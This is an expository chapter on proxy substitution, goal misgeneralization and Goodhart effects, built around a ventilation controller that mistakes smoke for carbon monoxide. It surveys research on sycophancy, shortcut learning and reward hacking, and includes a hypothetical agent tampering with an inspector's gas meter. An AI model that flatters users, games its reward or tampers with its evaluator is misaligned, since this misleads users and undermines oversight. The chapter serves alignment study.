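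Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, apply this theory to AI systems that tell users what they want to hear. Their simplest agent can either agree with a mistaken user or correct them. Its world model has a single number θ, which is the chance of approval if it agrees. It assumes that the chance of approval for an honest correction is 1 − θ, so it can't represent a world where people usually approve of both. If the agent agrees a fraction π of the time, and the true chances of approval are p_A for agreement and p_H for honesty, the best fit is

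θ* = π p_A + (1 − π)(1 − p_H)

The agent agrees if θ* is above 0.5. Suppose users approve of 80% of honest corrections and 60% of agreeing replies. An agent that always agrees learns θ* = 0.6, concludes that honesty would win approval only 40% of the time, and keeps agreeing. An agent that is always honest learns θ* = 0.2 and stays honest. The table compares this kind of agent with one that can represent the two approval rates separately.

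| Approval of honesty | Approval of agreement | Agent with one number | Agent with two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30% | Honest | Honest |
| 80% | 60% | Either, depending on how it starts | Honest |
| 40% | 30% | Alternates | Honest |
| 40% | 70% | Agrees | Agrees |

An agent without the right variables can settle on the wrong behaviour even when users reward the right behaviour more. Xu and colleagues report that six families of language models behaved as predicted, but this is weaker evidence that missing variables are the cause. Language models can discuss the difference between agreeing with someone and being right, so they probably represent the two separately, and something else could produce the same behaviour.

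### What is easiest to learn

Training often stops well short of the best fit. Networks tend to rely on features that are easy to extract, even when other features predict better. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the right answer) from its availability (how easily a network can extract and use it).

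Researchers created artificial data with two features mixed together in 100 input numbers. One feature indicated the right class 90% of the time. The other, the shortcut, was less reliable but had a larger effect on the inputs. They compared how much trained networks relied on the shortcut with how much a statistically optimal classifier would. When the shortcut was right 85% of the time and its effect on the inputs was 64 times as large, the networks relied on it more than the optimal classifier would. Deeper networks were more biased toward the shortcut. Linear models showed little bias, but adding a single layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it.

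They found the same bias with pictures of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the class. When the circle was four times the size of the square, a standard image network relied more on the circle's colour than the square's, even when the circle's colour predicted the class less reliably.

For the ventilation controller, the 0.8 and 0.2 from least squares may not hold for a different architecture. If the objective is a weighted sum, the units of measurement don't matter because the weights can adjust for them. If it is a deep network, and the thermometer's readings vary far more than the smoke sensor's, the network may come to rely mainly on temperature.

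Other experiments show that the preference for easy features can be very strong. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2020 study by Shah and colleagues in which each training picture combined a handwritten digit with a photograph. A 0 always came with a car and a 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. The networks relied entirely on the digits, and replacing the photographs didn't change their answers. Using larger networks or several standard remedies didn't reduce this reliance. But the 2026 paper also reports that the strongest components of trained networks do respond to the photographs.

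*Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) found that networks trained to classify textures relied on a few coarse features, although fine detail predicted the class better. This happened with every random seed. The networks could learn from the fine detail when the training data lacked the coarse features. The coarse features are probably easier to learn and remove most of the error early in training, so the remaining error does little to drive further learning.

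Fit and ease of learning aren't independent. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut was more available when it correlated more strongly with the right answer. In the original ventilation example, this would favour smoke for both its fit and its ease of learning.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, combine the two considerations in one formula. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training data. With N examples, the learner picks the model p that minimizes

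L(p) + N × (average divergence of p from the truth)

L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the model, estimated from how many examples a network needs to learn it. With few examples, L(p) dominates and the simplest model scores best. As the number of examples N grows, a more complex model's better fit eventually outweighs its larger L(p).

For the ventilation controller, smoke alone leaves 19% of the variance unexplained, and the mixture of smoke and temperature leaves 16%. If the errors are normal, using the mixture saves ½ log₂(0.19/0.16), or about 0.12 bits per rating. If describing the weight on temperature takes 10 extra bits, the controller should follow smoke alone for the first 80 ratings and the mixture after that.

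Marty and colleagues tested the theory by training networks to decide whether a pictured digit was greater or less than 5. The digit's colour was an easy but unreliable clue, and in some experiments a watermark was a reliable clue that required memorizing many patterns. They predicted how many examples networks would need before switching from one feature to another, and the predictions had a correlation of 0.976 with the actual numbers. More data didn't always help. It moved networks from colour to the digit's shape, but when there were watermarks, it later moved them from shape to watermarks.

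In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, a proxy can also replace the missing variable because it gives more frequent feedback. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the example of an agent whose goal is to maximize its evolutionary fitness. Eating rich food contributes to fitness and is much easier to learn. An agent with limited experience may even end up fitter if it learns to pursue food instead.

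The most detailed evidence about which features become goals comes from *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026). Brown and Young trained agents to reach an object with a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross, in a maze. In training, colour and shape predicted the reward equally well. They then gave each agent a choice between two objects in 276 combinations, including colours and shapes it had never seen.

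The agents' choices were fairly consistent. A single score for each object predicted which of two objects an agent would choose more often in about 90% of the pairs that Brown and Young held back. Shape usually mattered more than colour, crosses attracted the agents most, and black was the weakest feature.

Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of its features' values. In the simplest version, training on an object divides its value among its features in proportion to the square of each feature's salience. If shape has a salience of 2 and colour has a salience of 1, an agent trained on red crosses gives 80% of the value to "cross" and 20% to "red", so it prefers a blue cross to a red ring. The full model also allows training on one feature to change the value of another.

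These results don't establish a ranking of features that holds for every network. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, studied an earlier maze experiment in which agents had seemed to prefer colour to shape. They trained over 1,000 agents in a simplified version and found that the agents detected the object through one of the image's colour channels. Which channel they used was arbitrary, and retraining with a different random seed could change an agent's preferences. A designer who knows the task and the training data may therefore be unable to predict the proxy.

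### What is active when the reward arrives

Many agents learn a little from each reward as it comes in, so the timing of the reward can affect which variable becomes the goal. A simple rule from the psychology of conditioning, which Rescorla and Wagner published in 1972, shows how this works. Let Vᵢ be the value that the agent gives to feature i, and let xᵢ be 1 if that feature is active when the reward r arrives and 0 if it isn't. The change in value is

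ΔVᵢ = ηᵢ xᵢ ( r − Σⱼ Vⱼ xⱼ )

The term in brackets is the difference between the actual reward and the reward the agent expected from the active features. Each active feature gets a share of this difference in proportion to its learning rate ηᵢ. A variable the agent doesn't represent has no xᵢ, so it can't gain or lose value no matter how much the reward depends on it.

Suppose the inspector visits the morning after a fire. The smoke has cleared, but the rooms are still warm and gas is still in the air. The controller gets a bad rating while temperature is high and smoke is low, so it learns to avoid heat. The smoke level during the night would have predicted the rating better, but it is no longer active when the rating arrives.

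A memory of recent events can reduce this problem, and some animals have a specialized form of this memory. A rat that feels sick a few hours after a meal will avoid the taste of that food. Rats also learn easily to connect tastes with sickness and sounds with electric shocks, but find it much harder to connect sounds with sickness or tastes with shocks. So the variable a learner credits depends on how the learner is built as well as on timing.

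The conditioning rule also favours whichever proxy the agent learns first. Once a feature predicts the reward, the term in brackets is close to zero and new features gain little value. Psychologists call this blocking. Brown and Young found the same effect when they trained agents on one object and then on another. If the two objects shared a feature, that feature gained value and the new feature gained much less than it otherwise would have.

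In their model, the agent that has learned to value "cross" at 0.8 and "red" at 0.2 gives little value to "black" when it is then trained on black crosses. A black cross already has a value of 0.8, so only 0.2 is left to divide. "Cross" gets 0.16 and "black" gets 0.04. If the agent had started with black crosses, "black" would have had a value of 0.2. The agent also keeps its value for "red", although red no longer has anything to do with the reward. A controller that first learns to avoid smoke may similarly be slow to learn a better proxy, such as the sound of the boiler, if it gets a microphone later.

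The order of training probably matters less than these examples suggest. Brown and Young also tried a version of their model that ignored the order, and it predicted the agents' choices almost as well. They trained each agent only once, with one type of network and one type of task, so we can't say how strong the effect of order is in models that go through many different stages of training.

### A robot arm with a missing feature

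In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) studied proxy substitution with a robot arm that carried a cup and learned from people pushing the arm. The robot scored each possible path by a weighted sum of features, such as the cup's height above the table. Suppose a person pushes the arm away because it is too close to her body. If distance from people isn't one of the robot's features, it can't learn what she wants. But if the push also brings the arm closer to the table, the robot learns to carry the cup lower, because height is one of its features.

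The standard learning rule makes this mistake unavoidable. If θ is the list of weights, Φ_R is the total of each feature along the planned path and Φ_H is the total along the path after the push, the new weights are

θ′ = θ − α( Φ_H − Φ_R )

where α controls how fast the robot learns. The weights are costs, so a push that reduces the cup's height makes height more costly. The rule assumes that the person intended every change in the features the robot knows about.

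Bobu and colleagues wanted the robot to recognize when a push was about something else. Their method compares the person's push, u, with the gentlest push, u*, that would have changed the known features in the same way. Someone who wants the cup lower will push straight down. If the person pushes mostly sideways, much of the effort is wasted from the robot's point of view. The method measures this with

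β = k / ( 2( ‖u‖² − ‖u*‖² ) )

where k is the number of dimensions of the push. A high β means that the push was an efficient way to change something the robot knows about, and a low β means that the person probably had another aim. The robot then learns less from the push, or nothing at all.

In the first experiment, 12 people each tried to correct the arm's distance from the table, its distance from their body or the angle of the cup. The robot didn't learn during the experiment. The researchers later calculated β for robots that knew about different sets of features. β was significantly higher when the robot knew about the feature the person was correcting. When the robot didn't know about that feature, the pushes still changed the known features enough to cause substantial unintended learning.

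In the second experiment, 12 participants corrected a robot that was learning as it moved. It carried the cup too high in two tasks and at the wrong angle in the other two. For each kind of mistake, the robot represented the relevant feature in one task but not in the other. Each participant tried both the standard rule and the cautious one, without being told how they worked. The cautious robot's paths were significantly closer to what participants wanted when the feature was missing, but there was no significant difference when it was represented. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the cautious robot, but they didn't think it completed the tasks better or understood them better.

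This is good evidence that sensible feedback can teach an agent the wrong goal when a variable is missing. We can't tell from it whether statistical fit or timing determines which variable becomes the substitute, because the only data was one push, and the feature that changed during the push was also the best fit. The robot also differed from the blind ventilation controller. The researchers assumed it could locate the person and all the objects, so the information was available, but no feature in its objective used it. The cautious rule keeps the robot from learning a wrong lesson, but the robot still doesn't learn the right one because the rule doesn't add the missing feature.

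A learner with a gap in its model can end up further from the truth than "nearest" suggests. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies robots that misjudge which options a person considered. In its example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper pack that contains more. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packs concludes that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. In simulations, some mistakes of this kind had no effect on average, but in the worst cases the robot learned the opposite of what the person wanted. The robot in the peanut example is wrong about the shopper's options, but it may represent all the relevant features of the peanuts.

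### Other possible outcomes

Training changes an agent's weights to reduce error or increase reward, and no part of the system searches for the variable nearest to the one its designer intended. The agent may come to pursue a single proxy, but other results are possible.

A blend of proxies is probably more common than a single proxy. Least squares gives a blend for the ventilation controller, and Brown and Young's agents behaved as if they added up the values of several features. Marty and colleagues found that networks shifted gradually from one feature to another where their theory predicted a sudden switch. A blend is still a proxy, since 0.8S + 0.2T is also a variable that correlates with carbon monoxide. But it makes the agent harder to predict, because a designer who has found that the controller responds to smoke may not think to test it in a heatwave.

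An agent can also memorize what to do in each training case. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that agents tend to memorize simple action sequences if training environments aren't varied enough. In Marty and colleagues' theory, memorizing is the shortest description of a very small set of examples. A controller that had memorized ten inspections might behave almost at random in an eleventh situation. This would be a failure of competence, and we couldn't predict the controller's behaviour by asking which proxy it pursues.

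A more capable agent might pursue the reward signal. In training, the inspector's ratings match the carbon monoxide level almost perfectly, while the best mixture of smoke and temperature explains only 84% of it. If the agent represents the ratings, it would probably pursue them if only statistical fit mattered. But it would need a model of how the inspector produces them, and smoke may be much easier to learn about.

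During a boiler fault, an agent that wanted good ratings might behave just like the original controller. It would still have to predict the ratings from smoke and temperature, so it would expect a good rating and leave the fans off. But suppose it had other ways to affect the ratings. Unlike the controller, it would then have reason to buy a gas meter to predict bad ratings, and to tamper with the inspector's meter.

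Some agents may have no stable goal, because two proxies can fit equally well. Berk's theorem then doesn't determine which one the agent will pursue. For example, a learner might believe that a coin comes up heads either a quarter or three quarters of the time, when the coin is actually fair. Each head triples the odds of the higher figure, and each tail divides them by three. After ten more heads than tails, the odds are 59,049 to 1, but with enough further flips they will reverse. An agent that kept learning and chose its goal this way could be nearly certain of one proxy and later switch to the other. Brown and Young observed consistent choices, which suggests that simple agents often have stable preferences, but they measured those choices after training had ended.

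Finally, the agent might learn the missing variable. Continued feedback corrects many mistaken goals. If the controller runs its fans in a heatwave and the designer penalizes the wasted energy, the controller can learn to give temperature less weight. But feedback about a boiler fault helps only if the controller can tell a fault from a quiet night.

The controller that has a camera but discards the colour of the boiler's flame could learn to use the colour, and Marty and colleagues' formula roughly estimates how long this would take. Suppose, as before, that 920 nights in 1,000 are free of smoke and 18 of those have gas. If the flame's colour reveals every fault, learning to read it would save an average of about 0.13 bits per night. If a network needs 1,000 bits to learn this from scratch, the savings would equal that amount after about 7,800 nightly ratings, or 21 years. Marty and colleagues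 suggest that pretraining makes complex features easier to learn. If a network that already recognizes flames needs only 50 more bits, about 390 ratings would be enough.

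## What happens when the proxy is optimized

On the training nights, the controller's learned proxy, 0.8S + 0.2T, explained 84% of the variance in carbon monoxide. Smoke and heat levels on those nights depended mostly on fires, the weather and the boiler. Once the controller acts to lower its proxy, smoke and heat also depend on its actions, which may not affect carbon monoxide the way fires did.

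### A smoke filter and a set of vents

Suppose the building has a smoke filter and a set of vents, and the controller has only enough power to use one. The table shows how each would change the air, in standard deviations.

| Action | Smoke (S) | Temperature (T) | Carbon monoxide (C) | Proxy (0.8S + 0.2T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the filter | −3 | 0 | 0 | −2.4 |
| Open the vents | −2 | −1 | −2 | −1.8 |

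The controller picks the action that lowers the proxy most, so it runs the filter and the carbon monoxide stays in the building.

In the training data, the gas fell by an average of 1 when the proxy fell by 1, so we would expect the filter to lower the gas by 2.4 and the vents by 1.8. The estimate for the vents is close to the true figure of 2. The estimate for the filter is wrong because fires raised smoke and gas together, and the filter removes only the smoke after a fire has produced both.

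A worse filter would have been safer, because if it lowered smoke by less than 2.25 standard deviations, the proxy would fall by less than 1.8 and the controller would open the vents. So a better filter, or a better planner that discovers the filter, can make the air more dangerous. A controller that represented carbon monoxide and aimed to reduce it would open the vents no matter how good the filter was.

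Language models can fail similarly. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) treats a learned reward as a weighted average of a true part and a spurious part. In its simple example, training on such a reward lowers the share of acceptable answers, even though the reward looked predictive in the training data.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as a collapse, caused by optimization, of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. The name comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four kinds (regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial) and note that they often occur together.

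Regressional effects come from noise. If the proxy equals the goal plus a random error, selecting for a high proxy also selects for a favourable error. Suppose the controller chooses a shelter from 100 rooms by picking the one with the least smoke. If smoke and gas vary across rooms as they did across nights, and both are normally distributed, smoke in the chosen room will be about 2.5 standard deviations below average and gas about 2.3. Gas in the room with the least gas would typically be 2.5 below, so the choice is slightly worse than the ideal one and far better than a random one.

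Manheim and Garrabrant say that this effect is unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, calls it the easiest kind to beat, because Bayesian reasoning can predict the shortfall. In the shelter example, the controller could correctly expect 2.3 instead of 2.5, but it would still pick the same room.

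Noise does more damage when very large errors are possible. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the outcome depends on how often extreme discrepancies between goal and measure occur (the tail of the discrepancy's distribution). They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, where optimizing too hard is useless for the goal, from a strong form, where it is harmful.

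For example, if one smoke sensor in 1,000 is stuck at an impossibly low reading, a controller choosing among 100 rooms has about a 10% chance of picking a room with a stuck sensor. With 10,000 rooms it almost certainly will, and that room will have an average amount of gas, so the longer search achieves nothing. If fumes from faulty boilers make the sensors stick, the longer search makes the controller more likely to send people into a room with gas.

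Extremal effects occur when optimization pushes the world into a range where the old relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. At moderate speeds, extractor fans remove smoke and gas together. At very high speeds, they can lower the indoor air pressure so much that they pull the boiler's exhaust back down its flue, so the gas level rises while the smoke level is at its lowest. A controller that learned its proxy on nights with moderate fan speeds has no data from high speeds. *Embedded Agency* notes that extremal effects are harder to anticipate than regressional ones because the change can be sudden. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) says that strong optimization leads language models to produce kinds of output that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where superficial features can dominate the score.

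Causal effects come from interventions. Manheim and Garrabrant describe three forms, and the building could have all of them:

- The controller can act on a shared cause of the proxy and the goal, for example by putting out a fire. This lowers both smoke and gas. Afterwards the remaining smoke may come from cooking and the remaining gas from the boiler, so the correlation collapses even though the air is better.
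- It can act on something between the goal and the proxy, for example by blowing fresh air at a gas meter to lower its reading.
- It can set the proxy directly and leave everything else alone, which is what the smoke filter does.

Each of these can happen even when the agent predicts the proxy correctly. The controller, for example, correctly predicts that the filter will reduce smoke. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from language models. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a reward model may learn to score answers by their length. Training on that reward then produces longer answers that are no better.

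Adversarial effects involve another agent with different goals. Manheim and Garrabrant mention a story in which British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras and people responded by breeding cobras. A contractor who earned a bonus for low smoke readings might likewise install filters and leave the boiler broken.

The designer could see the controller as a contractor of this kind, since training gave it a goal tied to the proxy and it found an unintended way to achieve that goal. But a contractor who knows about the gas can also hide it, while the controller can't plan to hide a variable that it doesn't represent. An agent that pursues people's beliefs, as in the depression example, could still mislead them about such a variable.

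A missing variable makes causal effects especially likely. If two actions have the same effects on smoke and temperature, the controller treats them as equally good, even if only one clears the gas. If clearing the gas takes any extra power, the controller will choose the action that doesn't clear it. A missing variable also makes extremal effects harder to correct, because the agent can't detect that the relationship between proxy and goal has changed. Regressional effects occur with any imperfect proxy, whether or not the agent represents the intended variable.

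### Objectives that leave something out

In the filter example, the controller could use only one device. Competition for limited resources is also central to the best-known theorems about incomplete objectives. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. A robot's objective depends on only J of them, where J < L. Each attribute has a minimum value, and raising any attribute uses up limited resources. The robot changes the world gradually, and its objective either reaches its maximum or rises without limit.

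Their first theorem is that if this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in its objective. That would increase its score, so the process would not have settled.

Settling at the minimum may not be a disaster, and some processes never settle. The second theorem gives the exact condition under which optimizing any incomplete objective eventually brings the person's utility down to any level u or below, however low, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The condition is that, for every u, the possible states with a utility of at least u form a bounded set. Roughly, this means that states that are too far away in any direction are either impossible or bad.

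To see why, take the set of all possible states with a utility of at least u. Because the set is bounded and includes its boundary, one of its states has the highest robot score. If an omitted attribute still has room to fall in that state, the robot could again lower it and raise one that counts, which would give a higher score than any state in the set. A robot that keeps approaching its best possible score must therefore eventually leave the set and stay out of it. If the set isn't bounded, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show how to construct an incomplete objective and a path along which the person's utility keeps returning to at least u.

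They also prove that, under some technical assumptions, diminishing returns are enough for the condition to hold. If each extra unit of resources spent on an attribute adds less to the person's utility than the last, trade-offs that were worthwhile at first eventually become harmful.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The first two are easier to measure, so the designers put only those in the objective. The table follows such a system from invented starting values, assuming that none of the four can fall below zero.

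| Stage | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | System's objective | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Highest true utility | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Highest objective | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimizing the proxy helps at first, but the later harm outweighs the early gain. The loss stops at 14.1 because of the floor at zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that in their version, true utility eventually fell below its starting value no matter which two attributes they put in the objective.

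This model omits attributes from the objective, but the agent's world model may still include them. The recommender might predict well-being accurately and still sacrifice it, like the controller that had a gas meter and a goal of low heating bills. The theorems also cover an unrepresented variable, since an objective can't depend on something the agent doesn't track. But they apply only if their other assumptions hold, most importantly that there is competition for resources. With enough power for both devices, the controller might run the filter and open the vents, and the gas would fall. The model also excludes actions that cause two attributes to improve at once, as opening the vents does, so it overstates the risk of optimizing proxies like smoke.

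The proposed remedies work less well when the variable is missing from the agent's world model. One is to keep every omitted attribute at its current level while the robot improves the others. Any gain in the objective is then a real gain, but a controller can't deliberately hold constant a gas level that it doesn't track. The other is for the person to revise the objective at regular intervals to include the attributes that matter most at the time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this improves utility if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough. The designer of the ventilation system can't add the gas level to the objective without first adding it to the controller's world model, although someone with a gas meter could still switch the controller off.

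Giving the agent the missing variable may not be enough either. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) uses a similar model and finds a condition under which some proxies are catastrophic even though they depend on every attribute. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) measures how much information about the true reward goes into the proxy. It proves that a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes the proxy will cause a catastrophe unless this amount is astronomical. It also proves that, under certain conditions, even a small amount of information allows some improvement on the present situation if the agent's capabilities are constrained enough.

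### Staying close to familiar behaviour

Another way to constrain an agent is to keep it close to behaviour for which the proxy is known to work. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define a proxy by its correlation r with the true reward under a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. They count it as reward hacking when an agent trained on the proxy gets less true reward than the base policy. Skalse and colleagues had earlier called a proxy unhackable only if it was equivalent to the true reward up to scaling, which almost no practical proxy is.

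Laidlaw and colleagues proved a lower limit on the true reward. Let ΔR be the new policy's gain in true reward over the base policy, and ΔP its gain in proxy reward, each in standard deviations under the base policy. Then

ΔR ≥ (1/r) · ( ΔP − √( (1 − r²) χ² ) )

The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the new policy's behaviour has moved from the base policy's. For each combination of state and action, we divide how often the new policy reaches it by how often the base policy does. χ² is the average of this ratio over the new policy's behaviour, minus 1. A policy that confines itself to half of the base policy's behaviour, and does all of it twice as often, has a χ² of 1.

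The proof splits the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and a leftover part uncorrelated with it. The leftover part has variance 1 − r² under the base policy. A change in behaviour can raise the leftover part's average by at most √((1 − r²)χ²), so any further gain in the proxy must come from the true reward.

For the ventilation controller, r is about 0.92, the square root of 0.84. Suppose the proxy is normally distributed and the controller can restrict itself to whichever part of its training behaviour scores best:

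| Share of training behaviour kept | Gain in proxy | χ² | Guaranteed gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best half | 0.80 | 1 | 0.43 |
| Best tenth | 1.76 | 9 | 0.61 |
| Best hundredth | 2.67 | 99 | −1.43 |

Moderate optimization is certain to help, but strong optimization may not. The last figure is a worst case, and the true reward would still rise if the errors were only random noise. If the controller never ran the filter in training, the theorem gives no guarantee for a policy that runs it.

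Laidlaw and colleagues turned the bound into a training method that subtracts a divergence penalty from the proxy reward. They tested it in four realistic environments and a small grid world. In the traffic simulation, a policy trained to raise average speed made autonomous cars block the on-ramps so that cars already on the highway could move freely. The table gives median true rewards over five training runs, where higher is better.

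| Environment | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with the best χ² penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2,280 | −57,380 | −1,150 | −930 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.68 | −2.65 |
| Insulin for diabetes | −72,600 | −599,000 | −47,600 | −43,400 |
| Chatbot trained on human preferences | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Not tested |
| Watering tomatoes (grid world) | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

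Optimizing the proxy alone led to reward hacking every time. Adding a penalty for differing from the base policy prevented it, but the kind of difference mattered. In the insulin task, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step chose similar actions to the base policy, but the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range. Penalizing only the difference in actions therefore didn't help, while penalizing the difference in the situations the policy reached did.

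These results are strong evidence that a proxy can correlate well with the true reward and still be disastrous to optimize. They are weaker evidence that a designer could get the same benefits in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues report results for the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, and a designer usually can't measure the true reward. The theorem also doesn't guarantee an improvement, since in some environments a better policy exists but no policy has a guaranteed gain above zero.

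Most of these proxies also omit things that the agent can observe. The insulin agent monitors the patient's glucose, and its objective puts too much weight on cost. The bound would be harder to apply to an agent with a missing variable, because the bound compares behaviour in terms of the full state of the world. If we compared only smoke, temperature and the controller's actions, we could miss that a policy had filled the building with gas.

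### Repairing a proxy

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) adds a learned correction to the proxy itself, which a penalty for unfamiliar behaviour leaves unchanged. The method trains a policy on the current proxy and collects examples of behaviour from that policy and a reference policy. An evaluator picks the better example in each pair, the method adjusts the correction, and the process repeats. Many harmful proxies give some behaviour too much reward, so the method favours lowering the rejected example's score over raising the other's. It also tries to leave the proxy unchanged where the proxy already agrees with the evaluator.

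They tested this on the traffic, pandemic, insulin and tomato tasks. Policies trained on the repaired proxies outperformed the reference policy in all four, and the method matched or beat every alternative, usually with fewer comparisons. The evaluator's answers came from a simulation based on the true reward, so the tests don't show how well the method works with people. In the insulin task, longer training on the repaired reward eventually made the results worse again.

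This method could fix the filter problem. The controller represents whether the filter is running, so if evaluators with gas meters prefer nights when the vents were open, the correction can lower the score for using the filter. The method couldn't fix the boiler problem, because a night with the fault looks the same to the controller as a quiet night. One of the method's guarantees assumes that the repaired reward agrees with every comparison, which is impossible if evaluators give opposite answers about two such nights.

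### When optimizing a proxy is harmless

If the building had no filter, the controller's best option would be to open the vents. Suppose the building had several sets of vents of different sizes, and each set lowered smoke, temperature and carbon monoxide in the same proportions. The set that lowered the proxy most would also remove the most carbon monoxide, so the controller would behave as if its goal were to lower carbon monoxide.

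A proxy is safe to optimize if every available way of improving it works by improving the intended variable. For example, if the only way to lower a sealed gas meter's reading is to lower the gas level, a controller that pursues low readings will clear the gas from the air. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. Putting out a fire removes a shared cause, which improves the proxy and also makes the air safer. The outcome depends only on whether the action with the best proxy score is also good for the intended variable.

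Whether this holds depends on what the agent can do as much as on the proxy. The sealed meter is safe until the controller finds a way to open it. The frog that strikes at small, dark, moving things cannot produce such things itself, so in its natural surroundings it can pursue them as hard as it likes and will mostly get food. A more capable animal with the same proxy might starve if it could make small, dark objects move, because it could pursue those instead of food.

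### When the world changes instead

The frog can still go hungry if someone else fills its surroundings with moving cardboard. Similarly, the smoke filter and the boiler fault both leave people in danger, but they break the correlation between smoke and gas for different reasons. If the controller behaved exactly as it did in training, it would never run the filter, and smoke would remain a good guide to the gas in a fire. During a boiler fault, gas would still rise without smoke. By Manheim and Garrabrant's definition, only the filter produces a Goodhart effect, because the controller's optimization doesn't cause the fault.

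The two cases also need different remedies. A penalty for unfamiliar behaviour would discourage the filter, but it wouldn't help during a boiler fault, because the controller has always left the fans off on smokeless nights. Using a weaker planner wouldn't help either, since it would also leave them off. Goal misgeneralization often involves a change like the boiler fault between training and use.

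Mayflies lay their eggs on water, but *Why Do Mayflies Lay Their Eggs En Masse on Dry Asphalt Roads?* (Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics, 1998) describes six species that were also laying them on a road beside a mountain creek near Budapest. A female lays 6,000 to 9,000 eggs, and all those on the road die. Smooth, dark asphalt, like water, reflects horizontally polarized light, whose waves vibrate mainly horizontally.

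To find out what attracted the mayflies, Kriska and colleagues laid sheets of different materials on the road and counted the insects that landed on a small square of each in 30 seconds. Over 14 counts of one species on a May evening, 530 landed on shiny black plastic, 10 on shiny white plastic and 4 on aluminium foil. About 55% of the light reflected from the black plastic was polarized, compared with 8% for the white and 3% for the foil.

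Darkness alone didn't attract the mayflies, because they ignored a matt black cloth about as dark as the plastic. They also ignored the black plastic when the researchers held it vertically. The test surfaces were all at about the same temperature, so warmth can't explain why the mayflies responded to them differently.

Polarized light is therefore a proxy for water, and it worked well until people built roads. We can't tell from these experiments whether mayflies lack an internal state that tracks water itself. Some other insects check a surface after landing and leave if it is unsuitable. Kriska and colleagues didn't see mayflies do this, and suggest that the polarized light may be a strong enough signal to suppress their other senses. If so, a mayfly might detect that the road is dry but not use that information.

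Mayflies didn't cause the road to be built by seeking polarized light, so this is a case of a changed world. But the strength of their preference probably made the result worse. Ripples and light from below the surface reduce the polarization of light from a creek, so asphalt can look more like water to a mayfly than the creek does. An insect that accepted any surface with enough polarization might still have laid some of its eggs in the creek, while one that seeks the strongest polarization goes to the road.

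Biologists call this an evolutionary trap, in which rapid environmental change makes a formerly reliable cue lead animals into harmful behaviour. Szaz, Horvath and colleagues (2015), in *Lamp-Lit Bridges as Dual Light-Traps for the Night-Swarming Mayfly, Ephoron virgo*, found one on a bridge over the Danube. When they shone lights of equal brightness over the river, polarized light attracted on average 5 to 10 times as many mayflies as unpolarized light. On the bridge, the street lamps drew females up from the river, and the lamplight polarized by the asphalt then led many of them to lay their eggs there.

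People can remove the false cue even though they can't retrain the mayflies. *Bioreplicated coatings for photovoltaic solar panels nearly eliminate light pollution* describes a field test in which smooth black plastic attracted the most mayflies, while a weakly polarizing matt black surface with the texture of a rose petal attracted almost none. Szaz and colleagues suggest resurfacing bridges with concrete or gravelly asphalt to weaken the same cue, but expect the lamps would still draw mayflies away from the river.

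## Goal misgeneralization with and without a missing variable

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained agent competently pursues the wrong goal in a new situation, much as a mayfly does when it lays its eggs on asphalt. If the agent's world model lacks the variable that the intended goal depends on, this is proxy substitution. But the agent may also represent that variable and have a goal that doesn't depend on it. An observer would see the same skilful behaviour in both cases.

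### Coins, cheese and keys

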